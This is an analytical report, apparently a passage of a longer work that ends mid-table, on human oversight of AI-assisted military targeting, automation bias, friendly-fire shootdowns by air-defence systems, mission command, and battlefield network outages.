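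Missed targets are harder to count because analysts who look only at flagged images never see them. A staff can estimate the number by having analysts search a small random sample of images without the software and comparing their results with the software's. This takes people away from urgent work, so it is likely to stop when fighting intensifies. The anonymous officers said the checks on Lavender stopped after two weeks because the early results had been good.

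## Approving strikes under time pressure

After an analyst nominates a target and a board validates it, a commander or delegate still has to approve the strike. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*.

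In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports Mysyshyn's argument that approvers often lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International added that speed makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit it. The witnesses gave opinions rather than measurements, but a force can check its own procedures against most of what they described.

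An approval is a real decision only if the approver could have refused. The approver needs time to examine the evidence, some information from a source other than the software recommending the strike, and the authority to stop the strike without being penalised. Suppose Maven has flagged a rocket launcher at the edge of a village. An officer with ten minutes and live video from a second drone can judge whether it is a launcher, but with the same ten minutes and only Maven's yellow box, the officer can judge only whether to trust Maven. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, makes a similar point. When software merges several analyses into one output, the user makes one judgement about whether to rely on it instead of many small ones.

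US law may soon require human control. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and finds that nearly all would require some form of it. None specifies how much time, information or independence the human needs.

### How many minutes each target gets

Public accounts don't give the number of people who approved the 1,000 or more targets that US forces hit on the first day of the Iran war, so the staffing figures here are illustrations. One review post, staffed without a break, has 1,440 minutes in a day, or 1.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Ten posts have 14.4 minutes for each. A commander can also start from the time a proper check takes and work out the staff it needs:

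| Time for each check | Posts needed for 1,000 targets a day | Posts needed for 340 a day (the war's average) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 11 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 8 |
| 60 minutes | 42 | 15 |

Staffing each post around the clock takes two people working 12-hour shifts. Israeli staff reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, and at that rate a single post could get through 1,000 names in under six hours.

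The average time per target can mislead in both directions. If 300 of the 1,000 targets arrive in the first three hours, ten posts have only six minutes for each. But analysts may have studied an air base for years, so its approver mainly needs to know what has changed. A launcher that a drone found 20 minutes ago has no such history, so the approver should spend more time on it.

Ukraine's reviewers face a similar workload. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, the country's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people validate the targets. At that rate, ten posts staffed around the clock would have 8.4 minutes for each target. The article asks at what point exhausted staff are validating targets in name only.

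A queue of targets can discourage reviewers from refusing strikes even when their superiors do not. Suppose approving a target takes ten minutes and refusing it takes 40, because the reviewer must write down reasons and call the analyst. If the reviewer has an average of 14.4 minutes per target, refusing more than about one in seven will put them behind. A fairer design would let the reviewer refuse at once with a short reason and leave the rest of the work to whoever wants to nominate the target again.

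Reviewers also get tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a 2025 experiment on spotting undersea threats, software that pointed out possible targets didn't improve detection when participants were alert, but it seemed to help them keep up their performance when they were tired. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms, so a reviewer's certainty late in a shift is poor evidence that the target is right.

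### Experiments on advice from machines

The largest relevant experiment tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Russia. In *Bending the automation bias curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave people seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst suggested an answer, and they could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make officers too trusting, although the experiment compared different people and didn't train anyone.

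Few experiments of this kind have used military participants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the risk of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, according to the paper's statistical model.

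The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 percent, which is about the rate expected from guessing. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores.

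Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make too little trust a much bigger problem than too much. This figure looks inflated because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person, which would be about half of the rounds with AI advice. But its total is 1,592, and the 702 civilians should have had only about 1,560 rounds with AI advice altogether, since each person completed five easier rounds and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine conditions.

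*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol. Participants identified it from memory, heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's advice was random. In a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. In an online experiment with 423 participants, they did so 67 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

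The robots had said in their introductions that they could make mistakes, and participants had no time limit. Giving the robot a human appearance made little difference, since a machine that answered only in a text box still changed people's minds 65 percent of the time.

The two sets of results differ partly because they measure different things, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. A cadet could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. People who can't check an answer have little basis for rejecting the machine's. An officer who sees a target only through the software that proposed it is in the same position. However, Holbrook and colleagues didn't set out to imitate real targeting, and they told nobody whether earlier answers had been right, which real reviewers sometimes find out.

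Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 American civilians judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw one from software that they knew was 92.3 percent accurate, and answered again. The software improved their accuracy at every time limit, and most at two seconds, but when it was wrong it made them less accurate at every limit. On average, people using the software did worse than the software alone, too often rejecting its correct answers and accepting its mistakes.

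Surveys of serving officers show more caution. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in AI in a series of imaginary wars. On a scale from zero to one, trust averaged 0.68 when people and software shared control and 0.59 when the software was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most civilian deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Lushenko cites research in which senior British officers weighed largely similar factors. These opinions concern hypothetical systems, and an officer who holds them may still accept the software's answer at the end of a long shift.

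Evidence of too little trust also comes from cybersecurity. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with security advice when it came from an AI. Kahn and colleagues recall a deadly case of distrust from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct output from their air defence system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

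### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans, and US forces had received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Corolla. A US team followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and saw him loading water containers, which it mistook for explosives. The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake on 17 September.

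The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying it out, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. The published findings don't mention any AI advice.

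The team had eight hours, far more than the 14.4 minutes in the illustration. But once they suspected the car, the extra time only gave them more ordinary errands to mistake for preparations for an attack.

Supporters of military AI can reasonably argue that software would have helped. Fatigue and anger about an earlier bombing don't affect a detector, which could have searched every frame for people and flagged the child. Other software could have checked the addresses Ahmadi visited against a list of aid organisations, or reminded the team how common white Corollas are in Kabul.

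The child is the strongest example, because a detector would have had something visible to find. But the warning would have had to reach someone able to stop the launch within two minutes, and the team would have had to believe it. If the detector had raised false alarms all day, the team might have ignored it, much as F-35 mechanics learned to ignore ALIS. The containers are a weaker example, since no ordinary camera can see whether a closed container holds water. Software trained on past attacks might have given them a high threat score, and the ICRC warns that users are especially prone to rely too much on an output that fits what they expect.

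Software would probably help most if it only looked for reasons not to strike and could pause the launch when it found one. A force could test this by showing old strike videos to two groups of crews and giving the warnings to only one group. The videos should include real threats, to measure how often the warnings would have let an attacker escape.

### Designing the approval step

Many proposals start by displaying the software's uncertainty. Cadets in the West Point experiment changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate under both labels. The cadets' response was sensible, but the advice was equally likely to be right under either label. A general warning doesn't help much either. Holbrook's participants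 were told that the robot could be wrong, and Hua's knew the software's exact error rate, but neither fact identifies which answer is wrong. A reviewer needs a warning about the particular target, such as "latest image 9 days old" or "radar and camera disagree". One of the Senate bills would require extra human review of uncertain or unusual outputs.

Reviewers can also record their own view before they see the software's advice. Participants in all the experiments on aircraft, pictures and faces did this, and many still switched to wrong answers. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether deciding first makes such switches less common. The record does let a force count how often people changed their minds because of the software, and check whether they should have.

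A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 60 percent of wrong targets, together they catch 84 percent. The gain will probably be smaller if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, because earlier research cited by Hua and colleagues found that people also lean towards a human partner's answer. The Kabul team shared one interpretation, so another reviewer watching the same screen might have added little. After that strike, Said recommended a "red team", people whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. A House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source rather than a second person, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

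Extra reviews leave less time for each one unless the force adds staff. With two reviewers for each target, the ten posts have 7.2 minutes per review instead of 14.4. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want people to review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, with one named person accountable for each engagement. With four reviews of each target, the same ten posts would have 3.6 minutes per review. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that requiring human control can add to the mental load on people already under stress. One careful review with a separate source is likely to catch more errors than four hurried looks at the same display.

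Limits on tempo protect the time people need to review a strike before approving it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive it, and some urgent defensive uses would be exempt. Unhurried people take about five seconds just to compare two faces, so the rule would do little for a planned strike. Limiting how many targets each post can approve would do more. At four approvals an hour, ten posts could approve 960 targets a day, and the commander would have to choose which targets went first. The evidence for slowing down is indirect. The ICRC notes that US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties recognises "tactical patience" as a useful technique, but the Kabul strike shows that patience isn't enough unless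 someone re-examines the evidence. Slowing down also carries a risk, since a mobile launcher may fire or escape while the strike is awaiting approval.

Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports already do this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. A headquarters could mix 20 false targets into 1,000 real ones, such as a picture of a bus labeled as a launcher. If reviewers caught 12, their success rate would be 60 percent, though with so few tests the true figure could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. The software must block a planted target from reaching a weapon, whatever the reviewer decides. None of the experiments described here tested this remedy, but it is the only one listed that directly measures how many known errors people catch. If commanders use the results to punish individuals, reviewers may start refusing good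 targets to protect themselves.

Counting refusals is easier and needs no fake targets. But a low count is ambiguous, as it is for analysts checking a detector's flags, so a force also needs an independent estimate of how often the nominations are wrong. Suppose a separate team examines a sample and estimates that 10 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong. If reviewers refused only five, they approved at least 95 wrong targets by that estimate. Commanders shouldn't set a quota for refusals, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting whatever was easiest to reject. They should also check what happened to the people who refused. Other staff may be less willing to refuse if they see that those reviewers lost their posts, or that a superior routinely approved the same targets an hour later.

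## Automatic air defence when there are only seconds

Armed forces automated air and missile defence long before they automated staff work because crews under missile attack have so little time. A missile detected at 30 kilometres and closing at 1,000 metres a second arrives in 30 seconds, and the crew can't slow the pace. An officer reviewing a planned strike usually has minutes, and a commander who wants a more careful review can allow more time.

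The crew doesn't get all 30 seconds either. Suppose, as an illustration, that the defenders' own missile (the interceptor) also flies at 1,000 metres a second and must hit the attacker at least 5 kilometres away:

| Time since detection | Distance of attacking missile | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 30 km | Radar detects an object |
| 5 seconds | 25 km | Software classifies it as a missile |
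| 20 seconds | 10 km | Last moment to launch |
| 25 seconds | 5 km | The interceptor hits |

The crew has 15 seconds to decide, or 1.5 seconds per missile if ten arrive together. To have time to see whether the first shot missed and then fire again, the crew would have to fire the first shot within 10 seconds of detection, which leaves 5 seconds to decide.

### From detection to veto

Radar detects an object and follows its movement, which produces a "track". Software then classifies the track, mainly by speed, height and path. Next, in a step called identification friend or foe (IFF), the system sends a radio query, and a friendly aircraft's equipment automatically replies with a code. A valid military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence could mean an enemy or a friend with a broken transmitter. Finally, the system chooses a weapon and fires unless somebody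 vetoes the shot.

In manual mode, a person chooses the target and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the software prepares the shot but waits for a person to approve it. In automatic mode, the software fires unless a person stops it. The names vary, and Patriot's "manual" mode, described earlier, would count as semi-automatic here. The choice matters most when the operator is distracted, because a semi-automatic system then lets a real missile through, while an automatic one may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

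### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, displays and missiles, recorded its own data, so the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare each of the crew's reports with the system's data from the same moment.

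Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. The identification supervisor selected the new track and queried its identification code, but the device that read the codes kept receiving signals from the area around the airport after the airliner had left. It picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor reported an F-14. Aegis never linked that code to the airliner, for which it had recorded only a code of the type that airliners use.

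One officer saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. Soon afterwards, a crew member who relayed track information began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing through 12,000 feet. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had a small readout directly in front of him with the correct altitude, but passed on the spoken report without checking the readout. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 37 kilometres but held off until the aircraft was about 19 kilometres away.

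Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Investigators matched one of these memories to the recordings and found that the airliner was falling through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Both supported Rogers's decision to fire, given what the crew had told him. But the investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis.

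Kahn and colleagues are only partly right to count this as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output, because the adviser trusted experienced colleagues and never looked at the readout. Rogers also had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, far more than the 15 seconds in the illustration. The gunboats, a jammed gun and a turn sharp enough to throw equipment off the consoles took up much of his attention.

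### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, got no IFF (identification friend or foe) reply and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

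The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had a poor picture of other aircraft nearby. Planners had also set the Tornado's route home without accounting for the Patriot positions.

The two inquiries found faults of several kinds:

| Kind of fault | Vincennes | Tornado |
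|---|---|---|
| Software and displays | The altitude data were correct, but the large screens couldn't show live altitude | The description of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Identification equipment | The query device didn't follow the selected aircraft | The Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew didn't know about; the battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second type of IFF |
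| Training | Most of the air-defence team was experienced, but one coordinator was not | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Rules | The captain followed them, and investigators recommended no change | The crew followed them, but they didn't adequately protect friendly aircraft |
| Crew expectation | The crew had warnings of a possible attack that weekend and knew that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas | The crew was watching for Iraqi missiles; the board listed no separate fault of expectation |

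In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White. Much less is public about this accident. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published only a summary of its classified report on Patriot. The summary indicates that the system mistook one aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile, so White's must have been the one mistaken for a ballistic missile. It discusses the causes of the accidents together, so readers cannot tell which faults applied to White's case.

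The board found that the encrypted form of identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that air defence systems were poorly connected to each other, and that software and procedures didn't suit the war. Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and designed for heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

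Patriot had the same problem as the detector in the city, on a larger scale. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system misjudged one observation in a million, for example, two million observations would produce two false targets. A crew could see no mistakes during the whole war and still be wrong to trust the next alarm.

### Shootdowns since 2024

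On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One crew ejected before a missile hit their jet, and another missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking the ships that night, and the Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the carrier's group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones around that time.

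The Gettysburg also used Aegis, but the Navy's investigators held the captain responsible for the decision to shoot. Press accounts of their findings don't mention an automatic firing mode. Faulty equipment also contributed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated IFF failures, including out-of-date information on the displays. The crew on duty didn't know the system wasn't working. A Navy officer said other ships had the same software problem.

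Expectations aboard the Gettysburg also mattered. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. Its captain had not expected aircraft from that evening's strike to join the air defence, and had called superiors to object.

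The veto also failed. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the carrier group did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes later. Both missiles were in the air within about a minute. A veto that depends on a report passing through several people is too slow for this kind of weapon, even when the report is correct.

The 2026 war with Iran brought more friendly fire. Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command at first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they were right, a pilot fired, and automation played no known part. On 4 December a US pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16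 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes a statement in which Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" but didn't attribute the mistake to automation.

Civilians have died too, including 38 people killed when an Azerbaijan Airlines jet crashed in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the plane. His statement doesn't establish whether the missile crew was using an automatic mode.

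### What changed afterwards

After the Vincennes accident, investigators recommended giving Aegis crews the option of showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF device follow the selected aircraft. They also wanted radio warnings to include the aircraft's code, because Vincennes had addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course and speed, and a pilot might not have realised the warning was for them. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defense secretary promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

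After the Tornado accident, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control station after take-off and have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was implementing the recommendations by May 2004. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for Patriot's operators. It expected Patriot to gain better links to other systems through the new MEADS programme, but the United States later dropped its plan to buy MEADS.

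Since the Gettysburg accident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, TWZ reports. These figures don't show whether crews now make fewer mistakes. The Navy removed many of the investigation's conclusions from the public version.

There is little public evidence that any of these changes worked. The Gettysburg accident suggests that the underlying problem remained, though the technical fault was new. Neither the Tornado's crew in 2003 nor the ship's crew in 2024 knew that their IFF had failed. Software could help by constantly checking the IFF against aircraft whose positions are already known. If, for example, none of 12 friendly jets answers a ship's query, the fault is probably on the ship.

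Counting shootdowns is a poor way to judge a repair because they are rare. At a rate of two in 41,000 missions, a force that fixed nothing would still have roughly a 60 percent chance of flying 10,000 missions without a shootdown. Counting failed IFF replies and friendly aircraft that the software wrongly classified as hostile would show much sooner whether the repair worked.

### The case for automatic mode

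Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 is the best argument for automation in these accounts. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board doesn't estimate how many a slower crew would have missed. But with ten missiles arriving at once and 1.5 seconds for each, people couldn't examine them one by one.

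Holding fire can also get people killed. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark. The US military then revised its rules to make clear that a captain didn't have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Rogers had the Stark in mind when deciding whether to fire on the airliner.

The case for automatic mode is strongest when a ship or battery faces many missiles in an area with no friendly or civilian aircraft, and much weaker during a quiet spell near a busy airport. A force can therefore change the mode as conditions change, and use different modes for different weapons. On the day of the accident, Vincennes had one short-range gun in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on, while its long-range missiles required the captain to turn a key.

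Allowing automatic fire only against objects that move like ballistic missiles would reduce the danger to pilots, since no aircraft flies that way. But pilots would also need safe corridors and working IFF, because the software can still misclassify a jet. It appears to have classified White's as a ballistic missile when he was killed.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also expected future wars to involve aircraft and missiles at the same time, which would make that control harder to exercise. More control helps only if operators have other information, such as a second radar's view or a list of friendly flights, and can consult it in the seconds available.

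### Lessons for AI decision support

In the Vincennes, Tornado and Gettysburg accidents, the three with a detailed public account, people decided to fire. The harm came when someone acted on a wrong identification, so by Blanchard and Bruun's distinction these cases resemble decision support more than autonomous weapons. The experiments on automation bias suggest that staff work carries the same danger.

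Patriot treated the lack of an IFF reply as evidence of an enemy. A targeting staff makes a similar mistake if it treats a building as military because it isn't on the no-strike list. The list may be incomplete, so the software should show when somebody last checked that area.

The lesson about repeated reports also applies here. On Vincennes, people received a single wrong identification by voice, from a label on the large screen and in reports to other ships. It seemed well supported but had only one source, like the informant's report that reaches a map through three databases. Language models could make this problem worse by repeating one weak report in several fluent summaries. The remedy is to check the original report or reading, which would have taken only a glance on Vincennes.

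These older systems follow fixed rules, so the methods for repairing them carry over less well to image recognition models. Investigators could read Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile, see that the Tornado matched it and recommend a narrower one. Engineers could then run the same flight path through the new version to check the fix. An image recognition model has no such written description of a tank. Its developers can retrain it on the example it got wrong, but they must also test whether the retraining has made it worse at recognising something else.

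Small Wars Journal also argues that the 2003 failure affected a single battery, while a faulty AI model would repeat its mistake everywhere. This probably overstates the difference, since fixed rules can spread an error just as widely. Patriot's description of a hostile missile was generic, based on weapons from around the world, so other batteries presumably used it too.

The argument that automation is needed because there are only seconds to respond mostly doesn't apply to planned strikes. A staff choosing tomorrow's targets doesn't face an imminent attack from them, and even a mobile launcher that may escape within minutes usually allows more time than an incoming missile does. When reviewers of planned strikes have only seconds, it is usually because of their workload, which a commander can change.

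## Preserving commanders' initiative when plans break down

Commanders also choose how much their subordinates may decide without asking. Suppose a captain has orders to seize a bridge so that tanks can cross by dawn, and finds the bridge destroyed. Under mission command, the captain can look for a ford, because the order included the reason for seizing the bridge. The commander must state the purpose clearly and accept the risk that the captain will choose a different way of achieving it. The captain must understand the purpose, know the job well enough to improvise, and report the change.

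US Army doctrine bases mission command on seven principles, which Joint Base Langley-Eustis lists as competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Commander's intent is a short statement of the purpose, the key tasks and the result the commander wants, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The Army's main manual on command, *ADP 6-0*, illustrates initiative with the American paratroopers who landed scattered in Sicily in 1943 and fought in small groups. The US Air Force's *AFDP 1-1, Mission Command* likewise calls for training airmen to carry out missions when cut off from higher headquarters.

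### The case that AI frees junior leaders

A captain who quickly gets useful information and a workable plan has less need to wait for headquarters. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose using AI to condense reports going up the chain of command and distil guidance going down. They treat differences in what each level knows as a basic part of mission command, and don't want everyone to see the same thing.

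*Data Defeat*, a Modern War Institute essay by Major C. Wayne Culbreth, who develops AI tools for tactical commanders, applies a similar idea to a company of soldiers. The software would hide drone video from the neighbouring sector until something there threatened the company's mission, such as enemy tanks, and would then send a short alert. This could give the captain much less to watch. But because the software would filter information using the current plan, it might also hide an event that nobody had planned for, and the captain wouldn't know what was missing.

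Most of the evidence so far is about speed. In the Army's Ivy Sting exercises, a division's artillery soldiers received new software on a Sunday night, trained on it on Monday and used it live that afternoon. They had the support of a large staff, which a company doesn't have. The Air Force's MASH experiment also found faster work, but neither result shows that junior leaders made more of their own decisions. Ukraine's Kropyva is more relevant because it lets a scout send a target directly to the nearest battery.

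### The case that it brings seniors closer and narrows the options

The opposite worry is older than today's AI. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a prediction from the 1990s that mission command would die "with the last non-digital company command." Senior officers who can watch a small unit live step in when it does something unexpected. According to a study summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*, repeated interventions erode trust and leave subordinates less used to deciding for themselves.

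Culbreth describes a brigade staff of about 150 watching large displays in a protected command post, while a company captain sharing the same screen may be in a basement under artillery fire with one tablet. The company's other leaders are busy with supplies and casualties. The brigade can type messages directly to the captain, or even to a platoon leader. As an illustration, 40 messages that each take three minutes to read and answer would occupy the captain for all of a two-hour attack.

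Culbreth's main field example is the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk in late 2025, where defenders could see Russian troops infiltrating but couldn't respond coherently. The example shows that seeing the enemy isn't enough, but it is weak evidence that senior commanders interfered, because the defenders were also short of infantry. An army could test for interference much more directly by counting the orders that skipped a level of command during an exercise and asking captains which of their decisions those orders had changed.

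Software can also narrow what people consider by offering an answer early. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The organisers at first discouraged one team from using AI. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, yet one still said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

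Another exercise that month had a more mixed result. Army strategists drafting a response to a Chinese cyberattack ended up with a far less aggressive policy than Donovan first recommended, so they hadn't simply copied it. But they never considered Taiwan, and the AI's output didn't mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the scenario never mentioned Taiwan and the students missed it too. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and their players were staff officers and strategists, not junior leaders in combat.

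Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns that planning can also narrow to what a computer can count. US units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths because superiors used the body count to measure progress, though only 2 percent of American commanders in a later survey thought it an effective measure. Planning software that ranks options by expected losses and time could similarly lead a lieutenant to drop a plan whose main advantage was surprise. Lieutenants could guard against this by sketching their own plans before looking at the software's.

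### When the connection fails

There are two well-documented cases in Ukraine of a force losing a network it relied on. AI tools using the same connection would have lost it too, although neither case was a failure of AI.

On the night of 24 July 2025, Starlink's satellite internet service failed for about two and a half hours. Forces News' *Starlink outage cuts off Ukrainian frontline drone units during overnight global disruption* attributes the failure to an internal software fault, not jamming. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said that crews flew combat missions without video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) also quotes Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose system gathers video from thousands of drone crews. Dmitriev called reliance on cloud services a "huge risk" and wanted local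 systems that work without the internet.

Russian troops lost their connection for longer. On 5 February 2026, SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that weren't registered in Ukraine, OSW (2026) reports. *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Russian units had been using such terminals for almost all their front-line coordination, and that Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February. Ukrainian military intelligence said the Russians' substitutes didn't work (RBC-Ukraine, *Russian forces' Starlink alternative fails*, 2026).

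Most of these accounts come from the Ukrainian side, and the outage was probably not the only reason for the gains. The Counteroffensive's *How Elon's satellites nearly led to Ukrainian disaster* cites an assessment that the counterattack "may have exploited" the outage. Axel Springer Global Reporters Network's *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* found no fundamental shift along the front. It also reports that Russian shelling had picked up again by mid-February, but mostly against positions the Russians had mapped long before. Guns can fire at old coordinates without a network, but they will hit few targets that have moved.

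Staff software can behave in the same way. Some functions stop when the connection fails, so the user at least knows something is wrong. Others keep giving answers based on old data. The entries below are judgements, and the details depend on what each device stores.

| Function | Without a connection | What the unit needs to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Live drone video | Stops or freezes | Observers with radios |
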